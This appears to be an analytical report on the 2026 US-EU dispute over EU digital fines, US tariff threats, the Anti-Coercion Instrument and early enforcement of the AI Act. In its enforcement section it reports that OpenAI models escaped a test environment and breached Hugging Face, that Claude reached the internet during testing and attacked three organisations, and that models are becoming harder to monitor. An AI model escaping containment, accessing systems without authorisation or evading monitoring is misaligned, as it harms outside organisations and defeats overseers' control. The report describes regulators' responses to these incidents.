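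Greer responded the same day, saying that EU fines on Google exceeded 2% of the EU's budget and were larger than many member states' contributions. The 2% figure is roughly right if he was comparing Google's last two fines, which total €3.84 billion, with one year's budget of about €190 billion. He also said that the EU's actions threatened the stability of transatlantic trade. According to Euronews' *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, US trade representative says* (2026), Washington complained of "massive uncertainty" for American exporters.

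On 24 July Trump announced a Section 301 investigation. CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026) reports that he accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and taxpayers. He said on Truth Social that the case would begin immediately and that he expected to impose high tariffs as soon as possible. He also attacked earlier fines on Apple, Meta and Amazon, and falsely claimed that the EU had given no explanation for the new one. The Commission had published its two findings the day before.

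Trump also promised tariffs before any investigation, and announcing the result in advance would have given opponents something to use in court. ITIF welcomed the announcement but expected selective measures, because blanket tariffs would hurt American producers. Yan Guangpu, a trade specialist whom 冯 interviewed, thought the cost might fall on European exporters with no direct connection to technology.

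### Whether USTR opened the case

USTR almost certainly did not open the case in the months that followed. It would have had to publish a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and no notice about EU digital rules has been found there.

USTR's list of cases as of 9 May 2026 included none on EU digital rules. It did include a petition about South Korea's treatment of the online retailer Coupang, so American companies could file petitions, but it included none against the DMA. The list predates Trump's announcement, so it can only show that no case was already under way. Covington's survey is better evidence because it came out after the announcement. Covington says only that USTR "may initiate" an investigation of the EU's fines, and leaves the matter out of its table of pending cases. The table does include the case USTR opened against Germany on 18 June over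 drug prices.

The administration may have delayed because it was still rebuilding its general tariffs, or because it wanted to keep a digital case as a threat while it talked to the Commission. A formal case would also have started a legal timetable and required evidence that European lawyers could contest.

### Steel again, and the overcapacity tariff

In August the United States complained that the EU had not cut back its rules on companies' supply chains enough, according to Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026). It also accused Brussels of helping China evade tariffs. In October USTR began to examine whether the EU's carbon levy on imports harms American producers, Law360's *USTR Probes EU Carbon Tax's Impact On US Trade* reports. The American government had a firmer basis for its complaints about the supply-chain rules and the carbon levy than for those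 about digital rules, because the EU had promised in the Joint Statement to address concerns about the first two.

In October, Politico reported that the United States had again refused to lower tariffs on European steel and other goods unless the EU softened its enforcement of the DMA. Two people told Politico that the Commission had passed this message to member states at a meeting the week before. The Commission declined to comment. Penfrat (2026) quotes the report in a 22 October post on the social network Mastodon.

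This repeated Lutnick's offer of November 2025, but demanded only a change in how the Commission enforced the DMA. That would have been easier for the EU to concede, because the Commission can slow a case without changing the law, and harder for outsiders to detect. The tariff that the United States was offering to ease already stood at 50%, according to Bloomberg's *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025), so refusing cost the EU no more than it was already paying.

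In late November, USTR (2026) completed 14 of the overcapacity cases it had opened in March and proposed new tariffs. The proposal covers some goods from the EU, China, Japan, India and ten other economies, but leaves out Mexico and Norway for now, according to Euronews' *US proposes new tariffs on 14 major trading partners, the EU included* (2026). The proposed rate for the EU is 15%, according to Euronews' *États-Unis : Washington veut surtaxer de 15 % les produits de l’UE* (2026).

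This tariff is separate from the one Trump had promised in July. USTR based it on excess production in manufacturing, and its findings do not concern the DMA, the DSA or digital taxes. USTR also included 13 other economies, so the Google fine is unlikely to have been the cause. The EU could repeal the DMA and still face the tariff, though in practice the United States might agree to drop the tariff in exchange for repeal.

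*Κομισιόν προς ΗΠΑ* (Gaveas, 2026), an article in HuffPost Greece, reports that the Commission rejected the charge of overcapacity and told Washington to keep to the agreed ceiling of 15%. European goods already carried the 10% forced-labour tariff, so adding the new rate to it would bring the total to 25%, above the ceiling. In the summer USTR had suggested that the two tariffs together would stay within the limits of its trade deals. In that case, the proposal would mostly restore the tariffs the Supreme Court had struck down.

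### Enforcement in Brussels

The Commission kept enforcing its digital rules in 2026. Besides fining Google, it fined Temu in May and AliExpress in July under the DSA. The Google fine was larger than either DMA fine of 2025, and the Commission imposed it two days after American lawmakers called for retaliation.

The Commission opened its first DMA investigations in March 2024 and fined Apple and Meta after 13 months but Google only after 28, which is some evidence of delay. American pressure may have slowed the Google case, but so may the difficulty of deciding how a search engine should treat rival services. The fine was less than 1% of Alphabet's yearly revenue, far below the legal maximum. But the Commission had been just as lenient with Apple before the USTR threat, so the size of the fine is weak evidence that the threat worked.

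The EU was more flexible about laws it had not yet passed. A draft law on space services had included extra rules for networks of more than 1,000 satellites, which would have mainly affected American operators. ITIF, citing USTR, reports that the EU removed these rules in December 2025. It is unclear whether the threat influenced that decision. A draft is much easier to change than a law in force, and the Commission loses less authority by changing one.

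### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU has had a law for threats of this kind since the end of 2023. The Anti-Coercion Instrument applies when a foreign country uses trade or investment measures, or threatens to use them, to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a policy. The procedure has four steps:

1. The Commission examines the foreign measure, normally within four months.
2. The member states decide whether it amounts to coercion, normally within eight weeks. This takes a qualified majority, which means at least 15 of the 27 states with 65% of the EU's population.
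3. The Commission tries to end the coercion through talks, mediation or arbitration.
4. If that fails, the Commission can adopt countermeasures, subject to a committee of member states.

The countermeasures can include tariffs, limits on trade in services, exclusion from public contracts, and restrictions on investment or intellectual property. The EU could therefore retaliate against American companies in technology and finance, sectors in which the United States has its large surplus, instead of taxing American goods.

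The American demand of October fits the definition closely because it made tariff relief depend on how the EU enforces its own law. Ribera had already called the earlier version "blackmail". Yet there is no sign that the Commission began the procedure over the digital dispute. Some of the strongest calls to use the instrument came in January 2026, when Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his plan to acquire Greenland. French President Emmanuel Macron wanted the EU to use it, but Trump withdrew the threat within days.

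The Commission has not given a full public account of its reasons, but several are easy to see. USTR never acted against the nine companies, so European services had suffered no injury that called for a response. The Commission also wanted lower steel tariffs and needed the United States to keep to the 15% ceiling. A finding of coercion would have needed support from governments whose exporters had the most to lose, and restrictions on American cloud or software services would have raised costs for the European businesses that depend on them.

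The EU also had a milder option. Gaveas reports that the European Parliament had secured safeguard clauses in the trade deal in case the United States broke its promises. These clauses suit a dispute over the 15% ceiling better than the Anti-Coercion Instrument does, because the Commission would not first have to persuade member states to accuse Washington of coercion. On 1 December, Euronews' *Will the EU stand firm as US tariff tensions escalate?* (2026) still left open whether the EU would retaliate.

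## What the episode means for enforcement of the AI Act

USTR's post did not mention the AI Act. But many leading AI developers are American, and the threat over European "fines" and "directives" could also discourage the Commission from enforcing the Act against them. The Commission gained its main powers to enforce the Act on 2 August 2026, less than eight months after the post.

### Who enforces the Act

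The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises the providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and include the models behind chatbots. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office also enforces the Act's bans and transparency rules where one company makes both the system and the model underneath it, or where the system is part of a very large online platform. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's own models, so the AI Office, rather than 27 national regulators, enforces those rules for it.

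Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models, those that may pose "systemic risks", must also assess and reduce dangers such as cyberattacks, biological incidents and loss of human control. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay".

According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission can demand documents from an AI provider, test a model or have someone else test it, and order the provider to reduce a risk. In an extreme case it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. Before giving such an order, it normally holds a "structured dialogue", in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. It can fine a company for breaking the rules, giving misleading answers or refusing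 access to a model.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A provider with a turnover of €20 billion risks up to €600 million, five times the fine on X. The same company would risk €1.2 billion under the DSA and €2 billion under the DMA, so the AI Act has the lowest ceiling of the three. The maximum is €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million, so smaller companies risk a larger share of their turnover. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory lose 30% of it.

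The AI Office has few people to enforce the AI Act. In July 2026 it had 145 staff, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its safety team, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget.

### When the rules apply

The Act entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The Digital Omnibus, the Commission's plan to simplify EU digital law, changed some of the dates. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* compares the old timetable with the new one.

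| Rule or power | Original date | Date as amended |
|---|---|---|
| First bans on harmful AI practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties of providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to investigate and fine those providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling users that they are talking to a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
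| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products, such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

### Enforcement so far

There is no sign that the Commission had fined anyone or opened a formal case under the AI Act by 6 December 2026. It had sent requests for information, which companies are legally required to answer.

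The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, did not name the companies. She told Euractiv that the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators. Questions about copyright went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal enquiries.

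The most serious matter before the AI Office concerns two American companies. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 11 September Regnier, the Commission spokesman who had answered USTR's post, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and mentioned the power to recall models.

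Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In November it sent further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

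Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had already called this an investigation in October. The Commission described it more narrowly in early December, when a spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open that month or in January, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

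A case could fail for reasons unrelated to American pressure. The Act exempts research, and both breaches happened during testing, so some lawyers doubt that the Act applies. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption is harder to defend for an experiment that breaks into another company's computers than for one that stays in the laboratory, but the Commission would have to persuade a court that the text allows that distinction.

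### AI cases under other laws

The Commission used competition law to act on AI before it had its AI Act powers. In early December 2025 it opened a competition investigation into a Meta policy that may keep rival chatbots off WhatsApp. Days later it opened another into Google's use of online content to train AI models and to produce the AI summaries on its search pages. *Competitiveness Check*, published by the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, presents USTR's threat as a response to events that included these cases. If so, AI played a larger part in the dispute than USTR's post suggests.

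In January 2026 the Commission opened a DSA investigation into X over its AI tool, Grok, after manipulated sexual images and possible child abuse material appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The investigation came about a month after USTR's threat and concerned the company whose fine had helped provoke that threat. The threat evidently did not stop the Commission from opening new cases against American companies, although few regulators would have ignored such images, even under US pressure.

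A weak AI Act would only partly shield an American AI company from EU enforcement, because the Commission could still use competition law against it, or the DSA if its product is part of a large platform. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has also banned systems that generate images like those in the Grok scandal, so a similar scandal could now lead to a case under either the AI Act or the DSA.

### Whether the law became softer

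The European Commission proposed its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) on 19 November 2025, 27 days before USTR's post, so the post cannot have caused it. The post could still have influenced how the European Parliament and the member states handled the proposal. Parliament adopted its position in March by 569 votes to 45, and negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules would otherwise have applied.

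The final law is stricter than the November proposal in several places, which suggests that the threat did not work on lawmakers. The Commission had proposed that companies no longer register systems they judged not to be high-risk, but lawmakers kept the requirement in a simpler form. They also restored a strict limit on using sensitive personal data to correct bias. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that they cut two months from the proposed delay to the rules on marking AI content. They banned AI "nudification" because of the scandal over Grok, an American product.

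The Commission proposed amending two existing regulations, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also amends a third, on machinery. Most of the AI Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to AI in machines, which now has to meet safety requirements under the machinery law instead. European machine makers have an interest in that change, but it does little for OpenAI or Google.

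American pressure from before November 2025 is harder to rule out. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry. In April, Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to object to the draft code of practice, a voluntary rulebook that helps providers of general-purpose models show they comply with the Act. Those objections concerned the part of the law that matters most to American developers.

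European companies, including three on USTR's list, were also pressing for changes to the Act. In July 2025 Christian Klein of SAP and Roland Busch of Siemens called for a revision. According to Markeviciute, Mistral had been among the Act's most outspoken critics while Parliament was debating it. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined more than 40 other European business leaders that July in asking for a two-year pause on the high-risk rules and the duties on general-purpose models.

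The Omnibus fits the European requests better. It delayed the high-risk rules, which affect banks, employers and manufacturers across Europe, but left the duties on general-purpose models in place. It also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of many systems that run on their provider's own model, which is hardly a concession to OpenAI or Google. The official reasons were also European. Companies lacked the technical standards they needed to show compliance, and the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* presents the law as a step towards "a more competitive European Union". American companies that sell high-risk systems also benefit from the delay, and Washington's complaints may have made simplification easier to propose. But European lobbying and the missing standards are enough to explain most of the Omnibus's changes.

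### Whether enforcement came later

The Omnibus delayed enforcement of the high-risk rules by 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for products. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that Parliament wanted guidance and standards to be ready first, and fixed dates so that companies could plan.

There was no such delay for general-purpose models. A year in advance, the law firm DLA Piper (2025) had given 2 August 2026 as the date fines would start, and the Commission's powers began that day. The AI Office used them 22 days later. Although it could easily have waited, it acted within weeks of Trump's promise of a Section 301 case over fines on American technology companies.

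The absence of fines after four months is weak evidence that the Commission is holding back. The first DMA cases took 13 to 28 months to reach a fine, and at that pace an AI Act case opened in December 2026 would lead to a fine between January 2028 and April 2029. The companies that the agents attacked may think five months is too long between the summer's incidents and a possible formal case, but the Commission could not compel answers until August and first tried to get them voluntarily.

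### Whether American companies get lighter treatment

Cornelißen notes that the August requests went mainly to companies that were not already talking informally to the AI Office. OpenAI and Anthropic were in close contact with it. The Commission was apparently sorting companies by how much they cooperated, which is a common way for a regulator to save effort, though a European start-up that received a formal letter while OpenAI was still talking informally might reasonably have felt unfairly treated. Both American companies later received formal requests.

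By December the two companies that reportedly faced the first formal cases were both American. This is harsher treatment, and Washington could call it discrimination. The obvious answer is that both companies had disclosed that their models broke into other organisations' systems. A fair test would compare how the Commission responds to a similar incident at a European or Chinese developer, if one occurs.

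The AI Office could also treat companies more lightly in ways that outsiders cannot see, for example by accepting a weak commitment in a structured dialogue or asking fewer questions. The public would have trouble telling political caution from ordinary cooperation. In October 2026 the US government was asking for this kind of quiet restraint in enforcement of the DMA. There is no evidence that the AI Office has shown such restraint, but it would be hard to detect.

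### Mistral's position

Mistral is the only company on USTR's list whose main business is developing general-purpose AI models. It has the same legal duties as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and it signed the same code of practice. According to Soares, Meta refused to sign the code and X signed only its safety and security chapter. Mistral therefore accepted more of the code than two of the American companies that the EU fined in 2025.

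The AI Act's basic duties apply to any provider of a general-purpose model, whatever its turnover, so a French company with a small fraction of Google's revenue has to comply. This weakens any claim that the AI Act discriminates in the way ITIF says the DMA does.

If the threat led the Commission to relax the Act only for American companies, Mistral would have to follow rules that no longer fully applied to its larger rivals. If the Commission relaxed the rules for everyone, Mistral would spend less on complying with a law it had criticised. If the Commission enforced the Act firmly against OpenAI, USTR might retaliate against Mistral, even though Mistral has no control over the AI Office and had asked for the rules to be delayed.

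### How firmly the AI Office is likely to act

A Commission official told Soares in July that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Researchers and campaign groups worried that the Office would be too patient with them. They wrote to von der Leyen and Virkkunen, asking the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve" and arguing that the law's credibility depends on penalties. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, wanted the Office to concentrate its small staff on the few companies with the most capable models. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies in Europe, complained that Europe had responded to the Hugging Face breach with "silence".

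Companies that deal with the AI Office have noticed a change since then. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, says the Office was very cooperative before August. He reads the first requests as a sign that it now expects companies to have their documents ready. His firm sells compliance services, so it gains when companies take enforcement seriously, but he has also dealt with the Office directly. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks the Office's powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over advanced AI.

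In November another group of campaigners and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to go beyond requests and use model evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also noted that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims. Limited capacity to check may be a bigger obstacle than American pressure, because an office with a few dozen enforcement staff can send letters to 30 companies much more easily than it can verify the answers.

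The Financial Times, as Uuk summarises it, reported that the EU was renewing its push for a global AI agreement after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, hoping that a weakened Trump would be easier to persuade. Virkkunen is pursuing the subject through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. The Commission might hold back on enforcement against OpenAI and Anthropic to keep those talks friendly, or it might conclude that it has less to fear from the White House than a year earlier. Touzet expected the first three to six months of enforcement to "set the tone for years". That period ends in early February 2027, shortly after the Commission is due to decide whether to open its first cases.
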